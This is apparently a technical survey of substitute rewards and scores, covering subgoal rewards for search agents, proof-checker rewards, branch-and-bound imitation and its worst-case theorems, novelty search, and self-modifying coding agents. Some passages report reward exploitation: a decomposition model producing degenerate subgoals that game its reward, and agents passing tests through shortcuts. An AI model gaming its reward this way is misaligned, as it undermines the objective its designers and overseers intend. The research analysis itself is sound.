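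One approach is to list some subgoals in advance and pay for each one that the agent reaches. Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlow*, did this for language models that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Their 18,000 training questions require the model to identify a chain of people, places or things before it can find the answer. Each of these intermediate entities became a subgoal, with a weight for its importance, and the weights for a question add up to 1. The reward for an attempt is

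$$R = R_{\text{final}} + 0.3 \sum_{i \in \text{solved}} s_i,$$

where R_final is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and s_i is the weight of subgoal i.

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an attempt that finds the first two entities but gets the answer wrong gets a reward of 0.24, and one that finds only the first gets 0.15. Because these rewards differ, the model can learn from a group of attempts that all fail. The list is fixed, so the model can't increase its reward by inventing subgoals. An attempt with a wrong answer scores at most 0.3.

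A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, but the reward can still favour a policy that answers fewer questions correctly. Suppose a cautious policy always finds every entity but answers correctly only 20% of the time. Its average reward is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A bolder policy finds every entity and answers correctly 35% of the time, and finds nothing the rest of the time. Its average reward is 0.35 × 1.3 = 0.455, so training would favour the cautious policy. With a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the bolder policy would earn more, at 0.385 compared with 0.3.

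Lowering the factor that scales subgoal rewards has no effect in a group where every attempt fails to reach the final goal. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the rewards come from subgoals, the factor multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation, so it cancels out. A subgoal reward of 0.003 would then change the policy as much as a reward of 0.3.

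The next table shows how the 7-billion-parameter version performed when Luo and colleagues removed one component at a time. The figures are the percentages of correct answers on seven sets of general questions, on BrowseComp-Plus (830 hard research questions), and on questions like those used in training.

| Version | General | BrowseComp-Plus | Like training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 46.2 | 23.2 | 47.8 |
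| Without subgoal rewards | 44.9 | 21.4 | 44.5 |
| Without hints during training | 45.8 | 20.1 | 42.1 |
| Without initial fine-tuning | 38.4 | 10.2 | 32.5 |

Subgoal rewards, which grade failed attempts, helped on all three, by 1.3 to 3.3 points. The initial fine-tuning, in which the model imitated successful attempts before any reinforcement learning, helped far more. In a related test, it helped reduce the share of questions that the system failed in all four attempts from 76.7% to 46.0%.

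Subgoals can also be skills instead of stages. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. It gives a weight of 0.35 to planning a safe path, 0.25 to recognising holes, 0.15 each to keeping track of the player's position and to spotting dead ends, and 0.10 to staying on the grid. But a language model has to judge how well the player did on each skill, which is harder than checking whether an answer names the right town, and the score is only as reliable as that judgment.

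*JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) tests whether subgoals track the objective for agents that carry out long tasks on websites. The more of its subgoals an agent had completed, the more often it completed the task. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship, was 0.503 without reinforcement learning and 0.516 with it. Encouragingly, training did not weaken the relationship. Some of the correlation is automatic, though, since an agent that completes the whole task will usually have completed most of its subgoals.

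The largest gain from subgoals comes from robotics. *GORDON* (2026) learns to recognise subtasks and measure progress from demonstrations, then trains the robot on one subtask after another. The robot succeeded 74.4% of the time on average across four long manipulation tasks. When trained on a single reward for the full task, it never succeeded. When trained on the simulator's own reward split by subtask, without the learned measure of progress, it succeeded 49.0% of the time, so the split alone gave about two-thirds of the full method's success rate.

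### Splitting the problem instead of the reward

A designer can avoid inventing a new score by turning a hard problem into smaller ones with checkable answers. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a teacher model receives a problem with a verified solution and writes two or three easier problems that use the same skills. Each has a short answer that an ordinary answer checker can grade. To check that the new problems are relevant, a model studies their solutions and then tries the original. The reward for each problem is still all or nothing, so a model gets no partial credit for an argument that merely looks promising. The new problems resemble the easier graphs that got training to work in Prakash and Buvanesh's path search.

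The benefit of rewarding steps can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If a task has 100 steps, such as following a ball under one of several cups through 100 swaps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get the whole sequence right about once in 38,000 attempts. This ignores the small chance that two mistakes cancel. The same model will get a block of 10 steps right 35% of the time. With eight attempts per group, about one group in 4,700 contains both a success and a failure on the full task, compared with 97% of groups on the 10-step block.

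*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) develops the theory for tasks like this, where every step follows the same rule. Any block of steps is then a valid problem that starts from the state where the previous block ended, and the checker for the full task can grade it. Even a wrong intermediate state is a good starting point, because the cup game has a correct answer from any position. Most searches lack this property. After a chess program blunders away its queen, the rest of the game is no longer representative of the original problem, and half a mathematical proof may have no statement of its own to check.

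A model trained to split a problem into subgoals can exploit the reward for splitting well. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) gives an example in which a system must work out a program from its inputs and outputs. One model proposes a subgoal, and a second model, which stays fixed during training, writes the next piece of the program. The first model's reward depends on the probability the second assigns to the correct piece, and includes no comparison of the proposed subgoal with the correct one.

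With this reward alone, the first model learned to produce degenerate subgoals that happened to work with the second model on the training problems. Even in training, only 2–9% of its splits were correct, and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. Adding a supervised training term prevented this. The result comes from a single training run, but the failure is easy to understand, because the reward measured how the second model responded, and a meaningless subgoal could produce the right response.

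### Rewards from a proof checker

Formal proofs are a more reliable source of step rewards. When Lean rejects a proof, it reports which tactics contain errors. Kim and Yun used these reports to train language models that write a whole proof in one go.

If the proof is correct, every tactic gets a score of 1. Otherwise, the tactics before the first error get a fixed score, d₁, and the first wrong tactic and all later ones get another, d₂. Later tactics get d₂ even if they are valid on their own, because the model wrote them to continue an invalid argument. The training method subtracts the group's average outcome from these scores and applies the result to the first token of each tactic. It then adds the usual GRPO signal for the whole proof.

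For example, suppose d₁ = 0.5, d₂ = −0.5, and a failed proof has six tactics, the fourth of which is wrong. If every proof in the group failed, the average outcome is 0, but the first three tactics still get +0.5 and the last three get −0.5. If three-quarters of the group succeeded, the same tactics get −0.25 and −1.25, a larger penalty because the successes suggest the problem was solvable.

This training produced small gains in most comparisons. With 64 attempts per theorem, it raised the success rate of an existing prover, STP-Lean, from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F, but the rate on ProofNet, a harder benchmark, barely changed, going from 19.1% to 19.0%. With 32 attempts, the rate rose from 55.9% to 57.1% on miniF2F and from 17.2% to 18.6% on ProofNet. A second prover improved by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points in all four comparisons. Kim and Yun also report that tactic scores beat outcome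 rewards alone in most settings.

One likely reason is that a tactic can be valid without being useful. To prove that x ≥ 0, it is enough to prove that x ≥ 1, and Lean accepts this step. But if x can be 0, the new goal is false and the proof can't be finished from there. The tactic still gets d₁. If one tactic rewrites an equation and another changes it back, each of them also gets d₁.

Kim and Yun interpret their method as an approximation to potential-based shaping, where the potential is the chance of completing the proof from the current point and drops to 0 after an error. Exact shaping would penalize the move to x ≥ 1 and give no reward for the pointless rewriting. The approximation is accurate about errors, which Lean can detect, but it treats all valid steps alike. Telling them apart would require estimating the chance of success, which takes computation and is noisy.

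### Progress for searching, success for choosing

The robot planner DISCO uses progress and the chance of success for different purposes. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained it on tasks such as packing a set of objects into a shelf. DISCO starts with a policy that can pick up and place a single object, then searches in simulation for sequences that pack all the objects.

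Progress κ(s) is the share of the objects' total volume that is already in the shelf. An action that changes the state from s to s′ earns κ(s′) − κ(s), so a sequence of actions earns the progress at its end minus the progress at its start. The tree search averages these returns to decide which branches to explore, so even a sequence that fails after four objects helps guide the search.

The system chooses actions by their estimated chance of packing every object, not by the volume packed. After searching for a while, it counts the leaves reached below each node. The share of those leaves in which every object is packed becomes the training target for a value network. If 3 of 12 leaves succeed, the target is 0.25. A position with 95% of the volume packed and no room for the last object gets a target of 0, because no leaf below it can succeed. On a new task, the robot generates several possible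 actions without searching and carries out the one with the highest estimated chance of success.

The following results are for shelf packing with 15 new arrangements of objects. Progress is the average share of the volume packed, and success means packing everything.

| Method | Progress (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search on progress | 24.3 | 6.7 |
| Trajectory sampling | 36.7 | 13.3 |
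| Reinforcement learning on progress | 71.0 | 20.0 |
| DISCO without its learned policy in the search | 65.9 | 6.7 |
| Full DISCO | 90.9 | 80.0 |

A reinforcement-learning agent that packs 71% of the volume but completes only one task in five has not learned to finish reliably. Placing an object where it fits now may not leave room for the next one. The method in the fourth row makes much more progress than trajectory sampling but succeeds no more often.

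Beam search keeps the 16 partial plans with the most progress and discards the rest. It solved 28% of the training tasks, while DISCO solved all of them. Beam search also never returns to a branch it has dropped, so the difference can't be attributed to the progress score alone. DISCO gives rarely visited branches a bonus, so it can recover from a misleading score. In one object-stacking problem, only the branches that placed a mug first led to success, because the mug had to support a later object.

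Saha and colleagues warn that a poor measure of progress can still bias the search, even though their reward is potential-based and their success estimates don't use it. The theorem compares complete policies, but a search with a limited budget can examine only some plans. If measuring progress by volume steers the search towards plans that start with the largest box, it may collect few examples of plans that start with a small one. The value network's estimates for those plans may then be wrong because it has little evidence about them.

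## Small errors in a local score that multiply down the tree

A designer can train a program to copy a slower rule that already makes good choices, instead of rewarding it for progress. In branch-and-bound, the rule usually copied is strong branching, which scores each variable by looking one step ahead. This works well on many families of problems, but in the worst case a program that copies the score almost perfectly can build a vastly larger tree than strong branching would.

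### Strong branching as a teacher

Before splitting a node, strong branching tries out each variable that has a fractional value. It solves the relaxations of the two children that the split would create and measures how much each child's bound improves on the parent's. Bayramoğlu and colleagues trace the rule to work on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The usual score multiplies the two improvements, Δ₀ and Δ₁:

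$$\text{score} = \max(\Delta_0, \eta) \cdot \max(\Delta_1, \eta),$$

where η is a tiny floor, such as one-millionth.

Suppose a node has a lower bound of 100. Splitting on variable A gives children with bounds of 104 and 105, so A scores 4 × 5 = 20. Splitting on variable B gives 101 and 112, so B scores 1 × 12 = 12. B has the larger total improvement, but the solver must deal with both children, and the one at 101 is hardly closer to being finished than the parent was. The floor matters when one child's bound doesn't move, because without it the score would be zero however much the other child improved.

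The rule is slow because choosing among K variables means solving 2K extra relaxations for each split. Solvers therefore use it sparingly and otherwise rely on records of how much the bound moved when they previously branched on the same variable.

Strong branching became the standard rule for networks to imitate because it builds very small trees but is too slow to use at every node, and a network can learn to predict its choices without solving the extra relaxations. Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on 100,000 strong branching decisions for each of four problem families. The networks chose the same variable as strong branching only 57–71% of the time, yet they solved problems faster than SCIP's default rule in most settings. Strong branching solved none of the largest set-covering problems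 within an hour.

### A close match with an enormous tree

Designers train these networks to match the teacher, and often test them on how closely they do. Cheng and Basu (2026) proved in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* that a close match does not guarantee a tree of similar size. For every n from 3 upwards, they construct a problem on which strong branching builds at most 2n + 1 nodes. On the same problem, another policy can match strong branching's scores to within any ε above zero, for every candidate at every node in either tree, and still build at least 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes.

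Their problem consists of n identical blocks. With n = 20, each block has five variables that must be 0 or 1, and contributes

$$24b + 148p + 4y_1 + 8y_2 + 8y_3$$

to a total that the solver has to maximize. The constraints are that 2b + p is at most 2, and that b plus any two of the y variables is at most 2. Because this is a maximization problem, the relaxation gives an upper bound instead of a lower one.

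Setting b to 1 forces p to 0, which loses 148 points. The best plan therefore sets b to 0 and everything else to 1, for 168 points per block and 3,360 in total. The relaxation scores higher, with 175 per block and 3,500 in total, by setting b to 1/2, p to 1 and each y to 3/4. The solver must lower this bound by 140 to prove that 3,360 is optimal.

| Variable to split on | Block's bound in the two children | Drops | Product |
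|---|---|---|---|
| b | 168 and 34 | 7 and 141 | 987 |
| y₁ | 172 and 172 | 3 and 3 | 9 |

If the solver splits on b, the child with b = 1 has a total bound of 3,500 − 141 = 3,359. That is just below the optimum, so the solver never has to split this child. The other child has one block settled and 19 left to settle. After 20 such splits, the solver reaches the best plan and discards everything else. It has built the root and 20 pairs of children, or 41 nodes.

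If the solver splits on y₁ instead, both children have a bound of 3,497 and both need further work. Splitting on y₁ in each block in turn lowers the bound by only 3 per level. At depth 20 the bound is still 3,440, so the solver couldn't discard any node down to that depth even if it knew the best plan from the start. The tree therefore has at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,151 nodes.

With scores of 987 and 9, a small error could never make a policy prefer y₁. Cheng and Basu therefore multiply the objective by a tiny number. This changes neither the best plan nor the two trees, but it pushes every improvement below the floor η, so every candidate scores η². Strong branching still picks b, but only because it breaks ties by taking the variable listed first. The other policy adds ε/2 to the score of y₁ and always picks y₁.

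The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the floor has erased a clear preference that a designer could restore by rescaling the objective. Still, the teacher's small tree depended on something that its scores did not contain, so even perfect predictions of those scores could not guarantee a small tree. Cheng and Basu get the same effect by capping every score at 9 instead of shrinking the objective, which makes b and y₁ tie. Two policies with identical scores then build trees of 41 nodes and at least 2,097,151 nodes, solely because they break ties differently.

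### How recursion multiplies an error

A bad split is costly because it can leave nearly the same problem in both children. Suppose a node needs a subtree of S nodes, and the solver first makes a useless split that leaves all of that work in each child. The subtree grows to 2S + 1 nodes. With k useless splits in a row on every path, it grows to

$$2^k(S+1) - 1.$$

A useless split at the root of a 41-node tree duplicates the whole tree, giving 83 nodes in total. Ten levels of useless splits give 43,007. A useless split at the bottom of the tree, where one node would have been enough, adds only two nodes, but an accuracy score counts it the same as a useless split at the root.

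Cheng and Basu also prove a version that doesn't depend on ties. In the original problem, where strong branching scores b clearly higher, a policy can differ from strong branching at only k of its n decisions and still build at least 2^(k+1) · n/7 nodes. With 100 blocks (n = 100) and k = 10, the policy matches 90% of strong branching's decisions but builds at least 29,258 nodes, compared with 201 for strong branching.

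That 90% covers only nodes that the teacher visits. In its own tree, the policy makes the wrong choice at all 1,023 nodes in the top ten levels. But it agrees with the teacher at every node below them, and there are far more of those, so its agreement over its own tree is at least 93%. Neither percentage measures how much damage the wrong choices do.

Small errors can also multiply when a solver adds cuts, which are extra constraints that remove fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Suppose a problem has 20 groups of three items, no two items in a group are compatible, and the aim is to choose as many items as possible. The relaxation takes half of every item, for a total of 30. Adding a cut for each group that allows at most 1 item lowers the bound to 20, which is the true optimum, so the solver needs only one node. If each cut allows 1.001 instead, the bound is 20.02. These cuts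 close 99.8% of the gap, but Cheng and Basu prove that any tree that splits on one variable at a time still needs at least 2,097,151 nodes.

A solver could avoid the difficulty in this example by rounding 20.02 down to 20, since the answer must be a whole number. But the error is realistic, because solvers sometimes loosen cuts slightly to protect against rounding errors.

### When the teacher is wrong

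Even a perfect copy of the teacher's score can perform badly, because the score itself may be a poor guide to tree size. *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching* (Dey, Dubey and colleagues, 2021) gives a problem with 2n variables on which strong branching builds at least 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes, although a tree of at most 4n + 1 nodes exists. For n = 20, strong branching builds over two million nodes, while the smaller tree has at most 81. The smaller tree splits on some variables that already have whole-number values in the relaxation, which strong branching never considers.

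Strong branching does much better on ordinary small problems. Dey and colleagues computed the smallest possible trees for ten kinds of problem with up to 20 yes-or-no variables. For every kind, strong branching's trees were on average less than twice that size. Nobody knows whether this holds for larger problems, because finding the smallest tree takes too long.

Cut selection has a similar fault. The natural score to learn from is bound improvement, which measures how far a cut moves the relaxation's bound. Efficacy takes less computation but measures only the distance from the relaxed solution to the cut. Cheng and Basu compare the two scores on a problem made of m blocks, each with two variables, x and y. Each block has a relaxed value of 7.9 and a best whole-number value of 6.

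- The tight cut lowers the block's bound to 6.75 but leaves both variables fractional. Strong branching splits on x and then on y, and ends up with two feasible cases, each of which still contains all the other blocks.
- The loose cut lowers the bound only to 7.75, but it leaves x at 1 and only y fractional. Splitting on y gives one child with no solution and one in which the block is settled.

The tight cut scores higher on bound improvement, 1.15 to 0.15, while the loose cut scores slightly higher on efficacy. With 180 blocks and at most one cut allowed per block, choosing by efficacy gives a tree of at most 361 nodes, while choosing by bound improvement gives at least 6,291,451. Unlike the result with tied scores, this one involves no error in the score.

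The blocks come from *Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations* (Shah, Dey and Molinaro, 2024), which also reports how often cuts make the search tree larger. On 100 random knapsack problems, 19.8% of the cuts enlarged the strong-branching tree when added alone. On 21 problems from the MIPLIB collection, one tree grew more than twentyfold after a single round of cuts, but no tree grew once the cuts had closed more than 20% of the gap. Bound improvement therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to tree size only when the improvement is large.

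### Results on ordinary problems

Cheng and Basu stress that their theorems describe worst cases. They say the results are consistent with the success of learned policies on structured families of problems, and they do not suggest abandoning strong branching or the policies trained to imitate it.

That success doesn't require close agreement with strong branching. On maximum-independent-set problems, Strang and colleagues found that the imitation agent chose strong branching's variable only 45% of the time, yet its trees averaged 40 nodes, against 387 for random branching. On larger problems, it agreed 40% of the time and its trees averaged 1,993 nodes, against 215,879 for random branching. PlanB&B agreed with strong branching even less often, but its trees were nearly as small as the imitation agent's on the test problems. Many disagreements must add few nodes, probably because a node often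 has several good variables to split on.

Accuracy is still an unreliable way to rank policies. In the tests by Gasse and colleagues, more accurate models usually built smaller trees. On large set-covering problems, for example, a model with 65.5% accuracy needed about 30,000 nodes and one with 51.8% needed 59,000. But on medium-sized independent-set problems, the most accurate network, at 56.5%, needed 1,841 nodes, while a simpler model with 48.0% needed 546. The network's node count on the same problem also varied by 88% on average between random seeds. Such instability is consistent with the theorems, but it doesn't prove that small errors were multiplying.

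### Training and testing a learned rule

Cheng and Basu recommend that researchers report how fragile a policy is as well as its average tree size. A tester can add small errors to the predicted scores, break ties differently, or override the policy's choice at a small fraction of nodes, and measure how much the trees grow. In the 20-block problem with tied scores, random tie-breaking would probably reveal the weakness at once, since three of the four fractional variables in each block are y variables.

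The loss function used in training could take account of the margin between the teacher's scores. A network trained only to name the teacher's choice gets the same label whether the scores were 987 and 9 or 10 and 9, although a wrong choice is likely to do far more harm in the first case. Penalizing that error more heavily would direct training towards the choices that matter. It would not help when the teacher's scores are tied or favour the wrong variable.

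A policy also needs training on the nodes that its own mistakes lead to. In *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) run the partly trained policy in the solver, label the nodes it reaches using strong branching, add them to the training data and retrain. They report that the policy explores fewer nodes than competing methods on four problem families, and performs substantially worse without this step. The policy learns how to recover from its errors, but it can still inherit the faults of strong branching, which supplies its branching labels.

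Agents that learn from subtree sizes train directly on tree size, so they do not need a teacher. For agents that do learn from a teacher, Cheng and Basu leave open for which families of problems, if any, closely matching the teacher's scores guarantees a small tree.

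## Rewarding novelty and productive descendants

Strong branching, like most other substitute scores, rewards immediate progress towards a goal. Sometimes a search can reach the goal only by going through candidates that score worse. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls their fingers outwards. To get free, the wearer first has to push their fingers further in.

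A search that keeps only its highest-scoring candidates will rarely get through such a stretch. It can do better if it rewards candidates for being different from earlier ones, or for what their descendants achieve.

### Deception

In evolutionary search, a fitness function is deceptive if the score rises along a path that leads to a dead end. Suppose a robot has to drive through a maze, and its fitness is higher the closer it finishes to the goal, measured in a straight line. One corridor ends 2 metres from the goal, behind a wall. The real route first leads the robot 8 metres away from the goal. Robots that drive into the dead end get the best scores and leave the most offspring, while the search discards robots that have begun the real route.

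This differs from reward hacking because the fitness is highest at the goal, so no robot can get a top score without reaching it. The score is misleading only for unfinished solutions. Potential-based shaping has the same weakness, since it preserves the best policy but doesn't guarantee the agent will find it in a reasonable time.

A designer could remove the trap by measuring distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line, but would already need to know the route. Lehman and Stanley argue that ambitious goals typically pose this problem. The useful intermediate candidates, which they call stepping stones, are hard to identify in advance, and so a fitness function that rewards them is hard to write.

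### Novelty search

Their alternative, novelty search, drops the fitness function. The designer instead chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where the robot finishes. The score of a candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where μ₁ to μ_k are its nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty is above a threshold when it first appears. The archive records where the search has been, which discourages it from going back. The search checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

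Suppose k is 3 and many robots have already finished in the dead end. Another robot that finishes there might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from its nearest neighbours, which gives it a novelty of 0.2. A robot that finishes in an unexplored corridor might be 5, 6 and 7 metres from its nearest neighbours, which gives it a novelty of 6. The robot in the corridor will have more offspring, even if it finishes further from the goal.

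Lehman and Stanley compared the two scores by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot, changing only the score between versions. In a third version, they gave each robot a random score. The table shows how many of 40 runs solved each maze within 250,000 attempts.

| Score | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

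Searching by fitness did no better than chance in the hard maze. It worked in the medium maze, but took an average of 56,334 attempts, compared with 18,274 when searching by novelty.

The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Untrained robots fall over at once, so a fitness function based on distance favours those that fall furthest, and falling far probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewarded any new pattern of movement, described by the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second. Once the search has found the easy ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright to do something new. Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average and those from fitness-based search 2.88 metres. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively.

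The behaviour description contains much of the designer's knowledge. Finishing position works well for a maze because the goal is itself a position. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its fitness, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Fitness treats all points at the same distance from the goal as one behaviour, so a robot on the real route can look the same as one in a dead end. The search did better with the maze divided into 16 squares, a much cruder description that keeps distant places separate. It still found the goal, although it took about three times as many attempts as with exact finishing positions.

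### The objection from large behaviour spaces

Rewarding novelty may fail when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that a robot could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Fitness-based search solved it in 2, which is not significantly worse.

The open maze is harder because a robot can be new there without learning to navigate, just by driving away at a slightly different angle. The length of the description doesn't seem to be the problem, since novelty search in the enclosed maze worked about as well with each robot's position recorded 200 times (400 numbers) as with it recorded once.

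One reply is to limit the kinds of difference that count and to bring fitness back within each kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced a method of this type called MAP-Elites. The designer divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells, or niches, and the search keeps the best candidate it has found in each:

1. Generate random candidates and place each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
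2. Pick candidates at random from the filled cells and vary them.
3. Measure the behaviour and fitness of each new candidate.
4. Keep it if its cell is empty or if it is fitter than the candidate already there. Go back to step 2.

*Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization* (2020) mentions a walking robot as one application, with distance as the fitness and how the robot uses its legs as the behaviour. A robot that hops on one leg competes only with others that do the same, so it survives even if robots that use every leg go further, and it can become the ancestor of a better robot. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites also tends to find a better overall solution than methods that look only for the best one, because it explores more of the search space.

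The grid stops the search from wandering endlessly, because a behaviour is new only until its cell has been filled. But the designer has to put the cells in the right places. If 90% of the filled cells in the open maze lay outside the walls, 90% of the parents would come from there. The grid also grows quickly with the number of traits. Ten divisions per trait make 100 cells for two traits, but 10 billion for ten. The designer can instead divide the space into a fixed number of irregular regions, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) describe in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*.

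MAP-Elites also takes a lot of computation. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) attributes its slow progress on problems with many parameters to its undirected variations. Vassiliades and Mouret note that it needs many fitness evaluations, and they proposed saving some by exploiting how much the best candidates in different cells often have in common.

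### A bonus for new proof states

As in the maze, the reward in formal proof search stays at zero until a proof is complete. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) used novelty to guide a language model that proves theorems in Lean.

The model writes a whole proof, and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the system cuts it off at the first error and adds the valid tactics to a search tree. Each node of the tree is a proof state, which consists of the goals still to prove and the facts available. Different tactics that lead to the same state share a node. The search then picks a node and asks the model to finish the proof from there. The reward for each attempt is

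$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attempt adds at least one new node} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The search ends once it finds a complete proof, so until then novelty is the only reward that guides it. New states get harder to find as the tree grows, and a branch that was productive early may have nothing new left. The system therefore gives recent attempts more weight. An attempt made 100 visits ago has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the weight of the latest one.

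The table gives the percentage of miniF2F problems that the system proved with two budgets, measured in proofs generated per problem.

| Method | 25,600 proofs | 102,400 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts, no tree | 58.4 | 60.2 |
| Tree search without the bonus | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| Bonus, all attempts weighted equally | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| Bonus, recent attempts weighted more | 59.6 | 62.7 |

The bonus helped only when recent attempts counted for more, and the gain was small. With the larger budget, the difference between 61.1% and 62.7% is four problems out of 244.

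A new proof state isn't necessarily closer to a proof. A prover can always reach a state that isn't in the search tree by adding an irrelevant fact, such as 1 + 1 = 2. This risk was limited because Xin and colleagues used the bonus only to choose where to search, not to train the model. Training on the bonus would have rewarded the model for generating irrelevant facts.

Xin and colleagues suggested that the next step was to train a critic to judge incomplete proofs. AlphaProof measures progress with a learned estimate of the steps remaining and adds a bonus for rarely visited subgoals to encourage exploration.

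### Agents that rewrite themselves

Novelty search keeps unpromising candidates because some of them may have good descendants. A search can also score a candidate directly on the descendants it has already produced. Researchers have so far applied this mainly to coding agents that modify their own code.

A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model instructions and tools for tasks such as editing files and running commands. The surrounding program is code, so the agent can edit it to produce a new version of itself, usually with the same language model. These versions form a tree, with the original agent at the root and each modified copy below its parent.

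The theoretical ideal is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected future reward. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaced them with tests. The system keeps an archive of agents, repeatedly picks a parent, has it create a modified copy of itself as a child, and tests the child on programming tasks. It picks parents at random, with probabilities that depend on each agent's own test score and number of children. The related Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always modifies the agent with the best score so far.

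*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. An agent could pass more tests because of a shortcut that makes its code harder to improve. Another could be better at editing code but not yet pass more tests.

### Clade metaproductivity

Wang and colleagues therefore score an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. In the search tree, this is the agent's subtree. If the search returns the best agent it has found, the clade metaproductivity (CMP) of agent a is

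$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big],$$

where C(a) is the clade of a when the budget runs out, and U is the share of tasks that an agent can solve. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best agent the clade will contain. Branch-and-bound adds up the values of subtrees because the solver has to process all of them, but here the maximum is appropriate because the user needs only one good agent.

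Nobody can compute this expectation during the search, because most of the descendants don't exist yet. The estimate pools the test results of every agent in the clade so far:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests taken in the clade}}.$$

For example, agents A and B below have two children each.

| | Own tests | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
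|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 24 of 40 | 31 of 60 (52%) |

By its own score, A is better. By the clade estimate, B is better, because its second child passed 60% of its tests.

CMP is defined by a maximum, but the estimate is an average. The search narrows the difference by giving more tests to agents that do well. A simple average of the three scores in B's clade would be 43%, but the second child took most of the tests, which raises the estimate to 52%. For an agent without children, the estimate is its own score, so the method can only correct a misleading score after the agent has produced descendants.

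To choose which agent to modify next, the search uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance promising options against uncertain ones. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\tau(1 + \text{passes}),\ \tau(1 + \text{failures})\big),$$

where the counts cover the agent's whole clade, and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The Beta distribution gives values between 0 and 1 and becomes narrower as the counts grow. A clade with few tests therefore has a wide spread and sometimes wins by luck, which gives the search a chance to learn more about it.

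The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and rises as the budget runs down, which makes the search explore less. If A and B were the only candidates, A would get the higher draw about 23% of the time at τ = 1, but only about 1% of the time at τ = 10, when a tenth of the budget is left.

The search also uses Thompson sampling to decide which agent to test next, but bases the choice on each agent's own results. It creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, the tree contains about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each. At the end, the search scores each agent cautiously, using a low percentile of the Beta distribution for its own results, and returns the agent with the highest score. An agent that passed 60 of 100 tests would beat one that passed 3 of 3.

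### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could implement a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's chance of passing a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on earlier events.
- The Gödel machine's proofs use none of the budget.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

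They also assume that the budget is finite and known, and that the machine knows how its performance will be measured.

In this setting, a Gödel machine holds only two agents, a parent and its child, and must choose which to continue from. It can't go back to earlier agents, so the agent it finally returns must belong to the clade of the one it chooses. The CMP of each option therefore equals the expected final result of choosing it, so choosing the option with the higher CMP is optimal.

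This explains why CMP is the right quantity to aim for, but not how well the pooled test results estimate it. Unlike the machine in the theorem, the actual search keeps the whole tree and can return to any agent.

### How well the clade score worked

Wang and colleagues compared each method's score for an agent with the best average test result among the agent's descendants. They excluded the agent's own tests and the branch containing the best descendant from their own estimate, so that it wouldn't have an unfair advantage. The table shows the correlations on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Scores based on more tests count more in the correlations.

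| Score | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade estimate | 0.78 | 0.63 |

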